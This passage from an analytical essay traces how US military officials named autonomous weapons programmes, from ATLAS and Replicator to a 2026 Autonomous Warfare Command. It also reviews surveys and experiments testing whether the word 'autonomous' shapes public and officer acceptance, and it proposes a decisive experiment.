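The engineers gave a better answer in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019). Bob Stephan, the project officer, explained that a soldier had to press a palm switch or "the firing pin will never get to the weapon". Russell objected that the Army could easily remove the human's approval later, and the palm switch has that weakness, since a small motor could press it. But Stephan identified the exact part that someone would have to alter before the machine could fire alone, and an outsider can check that part more easily than a promise to meet ethical standards.

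The programme's name, which includes the words "Lethality Automated", is odd because Army specialists had long avoided the word "automated". Don Reago, who directed the Army's work on night vision and sensors, had spent 30 years on what the Army calls Assisted Target Recognition. He said the Army had always avoided the more common term, Automated Target Recognition, because it played down the role of humans. In defending ATLAS, his colleagues called the things it would detect "objects of interest" and had to stop themselves from saying "targets".

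By October 2020 the second A in ATLAS stood for "Aided". Breaking Defense (2020) used the new name, and so did an Army video, Thompson (2020), *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*. Neither explains the change. The alarm of 2019 is a plausible reason, but the Army may simply have changed the name to match its specialists' usual vocabulary.

The programme continued despite the headlines. The wording had a large effect on the press coverage but no visible effect on what the machine was allowed to do. Since August 2020, 44 soldiers had tried the system at a test range in Maryland. The software displayed possible targets on a touchscreen, and when a soldier tapped one, the turret swung a 50 mm cannon towards it and the system chose the ammunition. The soldier still had to fire the cannon in a separate step, as the engineers had promised in 2019. The Army planned a live-fire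 test within a month and a decision on the project's future soon afterwards.

A duller name might not have kept the press away from ATLAS. In the same month as the ATLAS notice, Microsoft employees wrote to the company's leaders to protest against its work on the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a helmet display whose name contains neither "lethality" nor "autonomous". Defense One also describes SWORDS, an armed ground robot that the military sent to Iraq in 2007. The robot began to move its gun chaotically, which gave the soldiers near it more reason for concern than its name did. The military then ended the programme and abandoned research on armed ground robots for years.

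The phrase "human in the loop" also caused trouble, because officials used it to reassure people although it implied more human control than the policy required or the Army's head of acquisition wanted. In March 2019 the Army's undersecretary, Ryan McCarthy, told reporters that "our policy is having a human in the loop". When Breaking Defense used the phrase in a question to the Pentagon, a spokeswoman advised against suggesting that the department had any requirement in those terms. Two months before McCarthy's remark, the head of acquisition, Bruce Jette, had argued that a person could not approve every shot against a heavy artillery barrage. "There's not enough men to put in the loop," he said, according to The Next Web's *US Army's defense of killer robots* (2019).

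### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. She wanted systems that were numerous, "attritable" (cheap enough to lose) and autonomous, and she gave the Pentagon two years to field them, according to a Brookings transcript (2025). The project was described as "autonomous" from the start, and its name was not a reassuring term either. Pentagon planners had not given up the older phrase "human-machine teaming", however. A photograph caption in The Star's *Pentagon's AI initiatives accelerate hard decisions on lethal autonomous weapons* (2023) uses it to describe how they planned to overwhelm an enemy with drones.

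Replicator fell well behind schedule. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, attributes the delay to drones that repeatedly failed in testing and to purchasing mistakes. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that members of Congress criticised the stalled progress, and that the initiative had neither a permanent home nor consistent funding. Neither article says that the initiative lacked a home because the armed services disliked autonomy.

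The Pentagon then moved the portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new office under Special Operations Command, as it confirmed in a statement to The Washington Times (2025). In Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025), which calls the office a "Working Group", officials describe war games and plans for larger, longer-range attack drones. The move came just after the programme missed its deadline, and it put the word "autonomous", previously used in the programme's description, into the office's name.

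The group's title did not stop the Pentagon's leaders from seeking far more money for it. The group received $225.9 million in the 2026 budget, and the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for 2027, roughly 240 times as much. Requested spending on the whole field rose much less. According to Wall Street Journal figures in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), the Pentagon sought to triple its spending on autonomous warfare, with $74 billion for drones and defences against them. Some of the group's increase is therefore probably money that other offices would once have spent.

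### The reversal of 2026

On 23 April 2026 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the country's highest-ranking officer, was asked how autonomous weapons would fit into future wars. He answered that they would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026), and mentioned drones and command and control as possible uses. Selva had warned against autonomous weapons, but Caine did not specify whether the weapons would select their own targets, so the two may disagree less than it seems.

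Two days earlier, another general, Francis Donovan of the Marine Corps, who leads US operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, had ordered his staff to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command for the region. In its press release, SOUTHCOM (2026) says the new command will use "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned" systems and that its concerns include drug cartels and natural disasters. The release also mentions Donovan's interest in "human-machine teaming", so he evidently saw no conflict between Work's phrase and "autonomous warfare".

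Other organisations appeared in quick succession, and the people who set them up did not agree on a word.

| Date | Organisation | Who set it up or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Unmanned Systems Forces | Ukraine |
| 2025 | Unmanned Systems Forces | Russia |
| April 2026 | SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command | General Donovan |
| June 2026 | Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | Senate Armed Services Committee, in a draft law |
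| July 2026 | Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems | The Pentagon |
| September 2026 | Autonomous Warfare Command | Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary |

In the spring, Hegseth told Congress to expect a smaller "sub-unified" command, a headquarters inside an existing one, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. On 30 September, in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, he announced a full combatant command under a four-star officer. It would also have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over buying and training that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a May article about the smaller version, told contractors that the military creates a command to signal that a mission is permanent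 and central. On that reading, the rank of the headquarters matters more to suppliers than the word "autonomous" in its name.

Creating a new combatant command takes a law. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft would require the command, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported that the draft would only permit it. Officials described a "very long, very spirited" committee debate over whether to create a command, a new service or neither.

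According to a Pentagon memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, the command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners are to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass a law, the memo says, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could then start something like the command without the full legal status.

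The memo also gives the command's approved mission, which is to lead the Pentagon "in autonomous warfare" by building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The equipment is still called "unmanned", the word that Generals Welsh and Dempsey had tried to retire, and the kind of war is now called "autonomous". The statement does not specify which functions the machines will perform. A small attack drone that three people steer by hand from a trench would qualify as an unmanned capability, so the command could buy thousands of them without adding any autonomy.

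Hegseth's plans for staff make the title look odder still, because they apply "autonomous" to people. He wants career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", who will specialise in robotic systems, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Each military department is to give them their own job categories. The services will also set up component commands, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

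Robert Work had promoted new machines by promising that people would stay involved, but the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) now promotes them partly by promising to take people out. DIU's web page *Autonomous Warfare* offers to "substitute machines, fires and electrons for our troops in harm's way" and to overwhelm the enemy with "unmanned mass". This would remove troops from danger, which soldiers and their families have good reason to welcome. Remote control can also do that, so the promise leaves open whether people or machines will choose the targets.

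No serving officer appears to have publicly criticised the new command's name by early December. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, published his case for human judgment two days after the announcement, but he objects to handing close combat to machines, regardless of what it is called. Shanahan, by then retired, had insisted in June that a human must remain the "final decider", and he wanted Congress to write limits on the military's use of AI into law. Seven years earlier, he had worried about the wording of the ATLAS notice.

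David Petraeus, another retired general, uses the word "autonomy" freely. In a Foreign Affairs article summarised by Hvylya, he and Isaac Flanagan criticise forces that treat autonomy as a "gadget". They want commanders to learn to set a machine's boundaries, time limits, target criteria and conditions for breaking off before it leaves, because commanders may be unable to contact it afterwards.

Serving officers' silence about the name is weak evidence that they like it. The defense secretary announced the name himself, and in the same speech he announced plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by a fifth. An officer who found the name misleading had little to gain by saying so.

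### What sellers call their products

Companies have to describe the same machines to buyers who may be nervous about autonomy and to others who may have a budget for it. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) advise companies to communicate "outcomes rather than means". They are executives at Booz Allen and Shield AI, which sell such technology to the Pentagon, and they disclose their commercial interest.

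One example is an Army programme for small munitions that infantry can carry. Each munition circles, follows a moving target with its own sensors and strikes it precisely. In most of the Army's plans, a human still selects the target and confirms the attack. A seller who follows the advice would describe what the infantry unit can now hit, rather than make "autonomous" the selling point.

This is sensible, for the same reason that a contract is clearer without the word "autonomy", but a description of results alone can hide what critics most want to know. "Destroys enemy armour within 20 minutes of launch" could describe a munition aimed at a tank that a sergeant picked, or a munition that picks its target itself. Both might score the same in a trial. A buyer would also need a statement of who selects the target and when anyone can stop the attack.

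Yamada and Schaefer also warn that "sales-driven vendors eagerly add 'autonomous' to anything", from advanced autopilots to fully independent systems. They fear that industry marketing will define the word if the Pentagon doesn't. Vendors have more reason to use the label now than when the two wrote, because there is a $54 billion budget request under that heading. In 2012 the Board worried that the label would put buyers off a useful machine. Buyers in 2026 are at least as likely to pay extra for an ordinary machine because it is labelled autonomous, and then discover that it needs its pilot when it is jammed.

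If the Pentagon's leaders turned against autonomy, the same companies could describe the same products as aids to the operator. How often "autonomous" appears in brochures mostly reflects what the customer is funding, so it is a poor measure of how far armed forces have accepted machines that act alone.

### Other reasons for the change

The two armies with the most recent experience of large-scale drone warfare both called their new branches "Unmanned Systems Forces", while the Americans chose "Autonomous". All three expanded their forces of such machines, which suggests that acceptance does not depend on choosing the right word. Officials give other reasons for the expansion.

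The war in Ukraine comes up most often. Congressional officials said that the Ukrainian and Russian branches had influenced the Senate committee's proposal, along with lessons from Replicator. When he announced the command, Hegseth argued that Ukraine showed the need for a system that adapts quickly, rather than for any one type of drone. According to *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026), Caine told an Air Force audience in September that American troops must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems". He claimed that a new Russian recruit in some parts of the front might survive for only 20 to 30 minutes. An officer who believes that has a strong reason to want such systems, whatever they are called.

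The war in Ukraine explains why armed forces want drones in general, but they want autonomous ones because of jamming. A remotely operated drone is close to useless once the enemy cuts its link. Caine described Ukrainian drones that use computer vision to keep heading for their targets without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot. Jamming was already a concern before the war, since Work's 2015 list included jam-resistant weapons. But it is mainly a reason to let a weapon finish attacking a target that a person has already picked, which US policy classes as semi-autonomous. It is a weaker reason to use weapons that search for targets by themselves.

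Cost also gives armed forces a reason to accept more autonomy. Caine said that the "price of lethal exchange" was falling day by day, and "winning the cost exchange" is part of the new command's mission. Hegseth gave the name Project Agincourt to the team preparing the command, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in costly armour. Armed forces can use cheap drones in large numbers, but each drone steered by hand still needs people. Kallenborn reported three or four people per small attack drone in Ukraine, and at that rate flying a thousand at once would take 3,000 to 4,000 people. A commander with enough money for the drones but too few people to steer them will want software to do more of the work. Jette made much the same argument about artillery in 2019.

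Competition with China helps explain why the effort has outlasted changes of government. Work was thinking about China in 2015, and in 2023 Hicks intended Replicator to counter it. In July 2026 a Pentagon spokesman justified the new office for unmanned systems by saying that adversaries together produce millions of such systems a year, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Because this motive was there from the start, it cannot by itself explain the change of tone in 2026.

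Direct experience may also have won some people over. In June 2026 an autonomous boat found and recovered two Army helicopter pilots who had gone down near Oman. Caine credited sailors who had spent several years testing such vessels in the region. Their practice with a machine that worked built the kind of trust the Defense Science Board had hoped for in 2012. But a rescue is an easy case, and a crew that trusts a boat to find survivors might not trust it to pick targets.

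Orders from above best explain the speed, the money and the name. President Trump signed executive orders on drones in 2025. The July reorganisation took authority over drones away from the services, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*. A service that sets up a component command on the defense secretary's orders has complied, whether or not its officers are persuaded.

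That distinction matters because the earlier resistance seems to have been sincere. In 2019 the Breaking Defense reporter who covered ATLAS wrote that every officer and official he had asked, over at least eight years, wanted AI to help humans, not replace them. He concluded that culture, more than law or technology, kept the Pentagon from building weapons that kill on their own. A new name would not have changed the minds of people with that conviction, though a war might, and a superior's order might change what they do. Once the command is running, its name will be weaker evidence of acceptance than whether crews switch on the autonomous modes when they have a choice, and whether the services keep buying such weapons when nobody is making them.

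## What surveys and experiments show about wording

When the Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that the word "autonomy" put off some military leaders, it had no measurements to show how much. Survey researchers can measure such an effect by giving different words to different people and comparing their answers. The difficulty is that someone who rejects "a fully autonomous weapon" may be reacting to any of three things:

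- the label, which is the name alone, when the machine and its task stay the same
- the degree of human control, which is whether a person is in, on or out of the loop
- the situation, which includes what the machine is for, whom it protects and what could go wrong

To test whether the word itself causes resistance, a researcher has to change the label and nothing else. Most of the best-known polls don't do this.

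### When researchers vary human control

The newest large survey compares uses of military AI rather than names for it. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). These included analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes and, at the most extreme, a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

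In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and gave the self-operating defence system the lowest rating. Even so, that system's average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, and only slightly, at 3.89.

The description of the least popular system does not contain the word "autonomous", at least in English (the researchers wrote the questionnaire in German and had it translated), so people can react this way without seeing the word. The word could still make the reaction stronger, but the survey didn't test this, because nobody rated the same system under another name. The six uses also differ in their tasks, and recommending evacuation routes is more appealing than destroying enemy units, however much control a person has over either.

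Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people rejected lethal autonomy on principle, for example, whether they agreed that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. Those who did rated the self-operating system lower but were no less supportive of the six uses taken together. Belief that AI benefits society predicted support much better. People therefore seem able to dislike one kind of weapon without opposing satellite analysis. This is mild evidence against the worry that images of killer robots reduce support for other uses, although the survey called all six uses "AI" and not "autonomy".

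Older polls found more opposition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports an Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sixty-two per cent opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems and 21 per cent supported it. The name may not explain the difference from 2026, because the two surveys also differ in year, countries, answer scale and the weapon in question. A more recent American poll, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *New Poll Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance*, found large majorities for human oversight of autonomous weapons during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The group campaigns for such limits, and its questions were likewise about control, not vocabulary.

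### When researchers vary the situation

Michael Horowitz tested how circumstances affect support for autonomous weapons. Without any context, 48 per cent of his American respondents opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure, according to *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. He told other respondents, for instance, that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz explains that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that public opposition is "contextual".

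Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, objected in a post on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had tested only circumstances that favoured the weapons, leaving out malfunctions and civilian deaths. Horowitz replied that Carpenter's own earlier poll had already shown that most people start out opposed, so the useful test was whether favourable information about the weapons would change their views. He expected unfavourable information to increase opposition.

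Horowitz and Carpenter were arguing mainly about international law. Campaigners had cited the Martens Clause, an 1899 treaty provision that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience", and Carpenter thought that answers given under favourable assumptions were no evidence of what that conscience was. But both agreed that circumstances change people's answers. Horowitz's respondents were all judging autonomous weapons, so the label cannot explain why some groups were more supportive than others.

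A military parallel comes from Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who reported in 2017 that the troops who call in air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Some drone operators disputed the finding. If it is right, the preference depended on the danger at that moment, and the troops were choosing between kinds of aircraft rather than between names for them.

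### When researchers vary only the label

Carpenter ran the earliest of the label tests, reported in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013). YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans between 10 and 12 May 2013. Respondents first read that several nations were developing weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". Half then gave their opinion of "completely autonomous robotic weapons", and the other half gave their opinion of "completely autonomous lethal robots". In a second question, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and the other half read about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

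| Opinion | Using the weapons in war | The campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that the more alarming names made almost no difference, and that any difference was within the margin of error. In the university's announcement, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), she said that the idea of taking humans out of the loop frightened people, and that the label alone did not explain their fear.

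This is fairly good evidence that campaigners did not create the public's unease by saying "killer robots". It is much weaker evidence about "autonomy", because both versions of the first question contained "completely autonomous". The second question replaced "autonomous" for half the sample, but everyone had already read the word by then, and the replacement was a more frightening phrase. Nobody saw a milder one such as "automated". The test could also have missed a modest effect, because with about 500 people in each group, a gap of up to roughly 7 percentage points could have been due to chance.

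Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Opponents repeatedly wrote that a human must stay in the loop and that machines have no conscience, she reported on Good Authority, a political science site for the public. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. These comments suggest that opponents understood the proposal and disliked it, although the phrase "human in the loop" came from the question itself.

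Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether science fiction explained opposition to autonomous weapons. They asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they had the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. According to their summary on Good Authority, neither this reminder nor the term "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made them more opposed still. A general who worries about the influence of the *Terminator* films may therefore be right only about a small group of enthusiasts.

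In *A Drone by Any Other Name*, PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tested the vocabulary that Air Force generals had complained about, though only for civilian uses. They gave 877 Americans short scenarios, such as a government institute collecting water samples from the air, and randomly varied whether the aircraft were called drones, aerial robots, unmanned aerial vehicles or unmanned aerial systems. They also varied the aircraft's purpose and whether it was described as fully autonomous, partially autonomous or manually controlled. Neither the name nor the level of autonomy detectably affected support, but people rated security uses 1.36 points lower than environmental ones on a 7-point scale.

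The team repeated the experiment several times, and *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019* (PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues, 2019) combines six samples totalling about 7,300 people. With that many answers, a tiny label effect did appear. The name accounted for 0.2 per cent of the variation in support, and the technology's purpose for nearly 7 per cent.

The small effect was also the opposite of what the generals would have predicted. "Drone" attracted the most support, and the two "unmanned" terms the least. People who read "drone" were among the most likely to mention misuse and privacy, but they seemed less likely to worry about the machine's autonomy. At least among civilians thinking about civilian aircraft, the word doesn't seem to make people imagine an aircraft acting by itself, as General Dempsey and General Deptula had both believed it did.

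These are also the only experiments here that come close to testing the word "autonomous" itself, because some scenarios called the aircraft "fully autonomous" and others "not autonomous". The word did not put people off, and if anything, they slightly preferred some autonomy to purely manual control. So "autonomous" does not always alarm people, though it may still do so next to the word "weapon". All participants also read a definition of the aircraft, which may have cleared up misunderstandings before they answered.

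### Officers and cadets

People in uniform might react differently from the public. In Carpenter's poll, 73 per cent of active-duty personnel opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 55 per cent of the whole sample. Veterans and military families were in between, at 63 and 62 per cent. These figures fit the idea of a wary military, but the active-duty figure probably comes from very few people, because a sample that mirrored the adult population would include only about six active-duty personnel in every 1,000 people. The published results also do not separate officers from other ranks, or show how active-duty personnel responded to each label.

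In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran an experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will choose many of their generals and admirals (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army uses "a new AI-enabled military technology". Nine features of each scenario varied randomly, including the purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, casualties and regulation. The officers then rated their trust in the technology.

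*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, reports usable answers from nearly 100 officers. They trusted the technology more when it was not lethal, when humans supervised it and when international rules governed it. Their trust dropped sharply when it carried out strikes autonomously. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. One officer would accept a strike system with no human to hold accountable only if it were more than 95 per cent accurate, a demanding condition that renaming the system would not meet.

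The following month Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and they would accept less accuracy if it contributed a lot to the mission. Researchers have also surveyed Australian and Korean soldiers about AI, but Lushenko considers that work more descriptive than experimental, so it cannot show what causes the soldiers' attitudes.

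A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In May 2025, the cadets tried to identify military targets, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The cadets were better than the public at judging how far to trust the algorithm. Their training may explain this, though the researchers say they cannot prove it.

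To test the effect of a label, an experiment has to compare two names for the same thing. An experiment that changes only whether an adviser is described as an "algorithm" or a "human analyst" doesn't do this, because the terms refer to two different advisers, and someone may sensibly trust one more than the other.

| Study | People | Did the label vary by itself? | Did human control vary? | Did the situation or purpose vary? |
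|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | Yes, with "lethal robots" and "killer robots" | No | No |
| Horowitz, 2016 | Americans, not a representative sample | No | No | Yes |
| Young and Carpenter, on Good Authority | 1,000 Americans | Yes, with "killer robots" | No | No |
| PytlikZillig and colleagues, 2014–2019 | About 7,300 Americans | Yes, with four names for civilian drones | Yes | Yes |
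| Lushenko, 2023 | Nearly 100 officers, then nearly 500 cadets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues, 2025 | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | No | No, only the source of the advice | No |
| Jungherr and colleagues, 2026 | 9,000 people in nine countries | No | Yes | Yes |

The three projects that varied only the label studied the general public, and the two that studied officers or cadets did not vary it. None of the five compared "autonomous" with a milder name for the same weapon. The Board's explanation for military leaders' reluctance is therefore untested, although the public results give little reason to expect wording to have a large effect.

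### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would describe the same weapon to several groups of serving officers, changing only the weapon's name. For example, every officer might read about a drone that circles a stretch of coast for 30 minutes and attacks any enemy radar it detects, while an operator watches and can call it off. One group would read that it is an "autonomous weapon", another an "automated weapon", and a third a "radar-hunting drone".

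The researchers would then ask who can stop the attack, and whether the officer would want the drone in his or her own unit. The answers could come out in three ways:

- If officers who read "autonomous" more often think that nobody can stop the drone, and want it less, the Board was right about the misperception, and better explanations should help.
- If they understand the drone as well as the others do but still want it less, they dislike the word itself, and a new name would help more than an explanation.
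- If the name makes no difference, the resistance has other causes.

Half of each group should see only the name and a one-line purpose, because officers often come across a programme as a budget line or a briefing title. An effect that appears only in this half would mean that the word misleads people until somebody explains the machine. The researchers should also vary how much control the operator has and where the drone is used, from open sea to a town. They could then tell whether renaming the drone increases acceptance as much as giving the operator a way to stop it.

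The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough officers. To reliably detect a 10-point difference between two names, researchers would need about 400 officers for each name, and for a 5-point difference about 1,600. Lushenko's sample, split in two, would be large enough to reliably detect only a difference of nearly 30 points or more. He collected more data from each officer by presenting nine scenarios, and a future study could do the same, adding the name as a tenth feature of the scenarios. Each scenario would need a different machine, because an officer who saw one drone under three names would guess the purpose of the study.

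Officers may also give the answer they think their superiors want, especially now that the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command. Anonymity would help, as would asking officers to divide a fixed budget among several programmes, with the word "autonomous" attached to a different programme for each officer. Even a well-run study would measure only how officers react to the word now. It could not show how the leaders the Board described in 2012 reacted, before the war in Ukraine.
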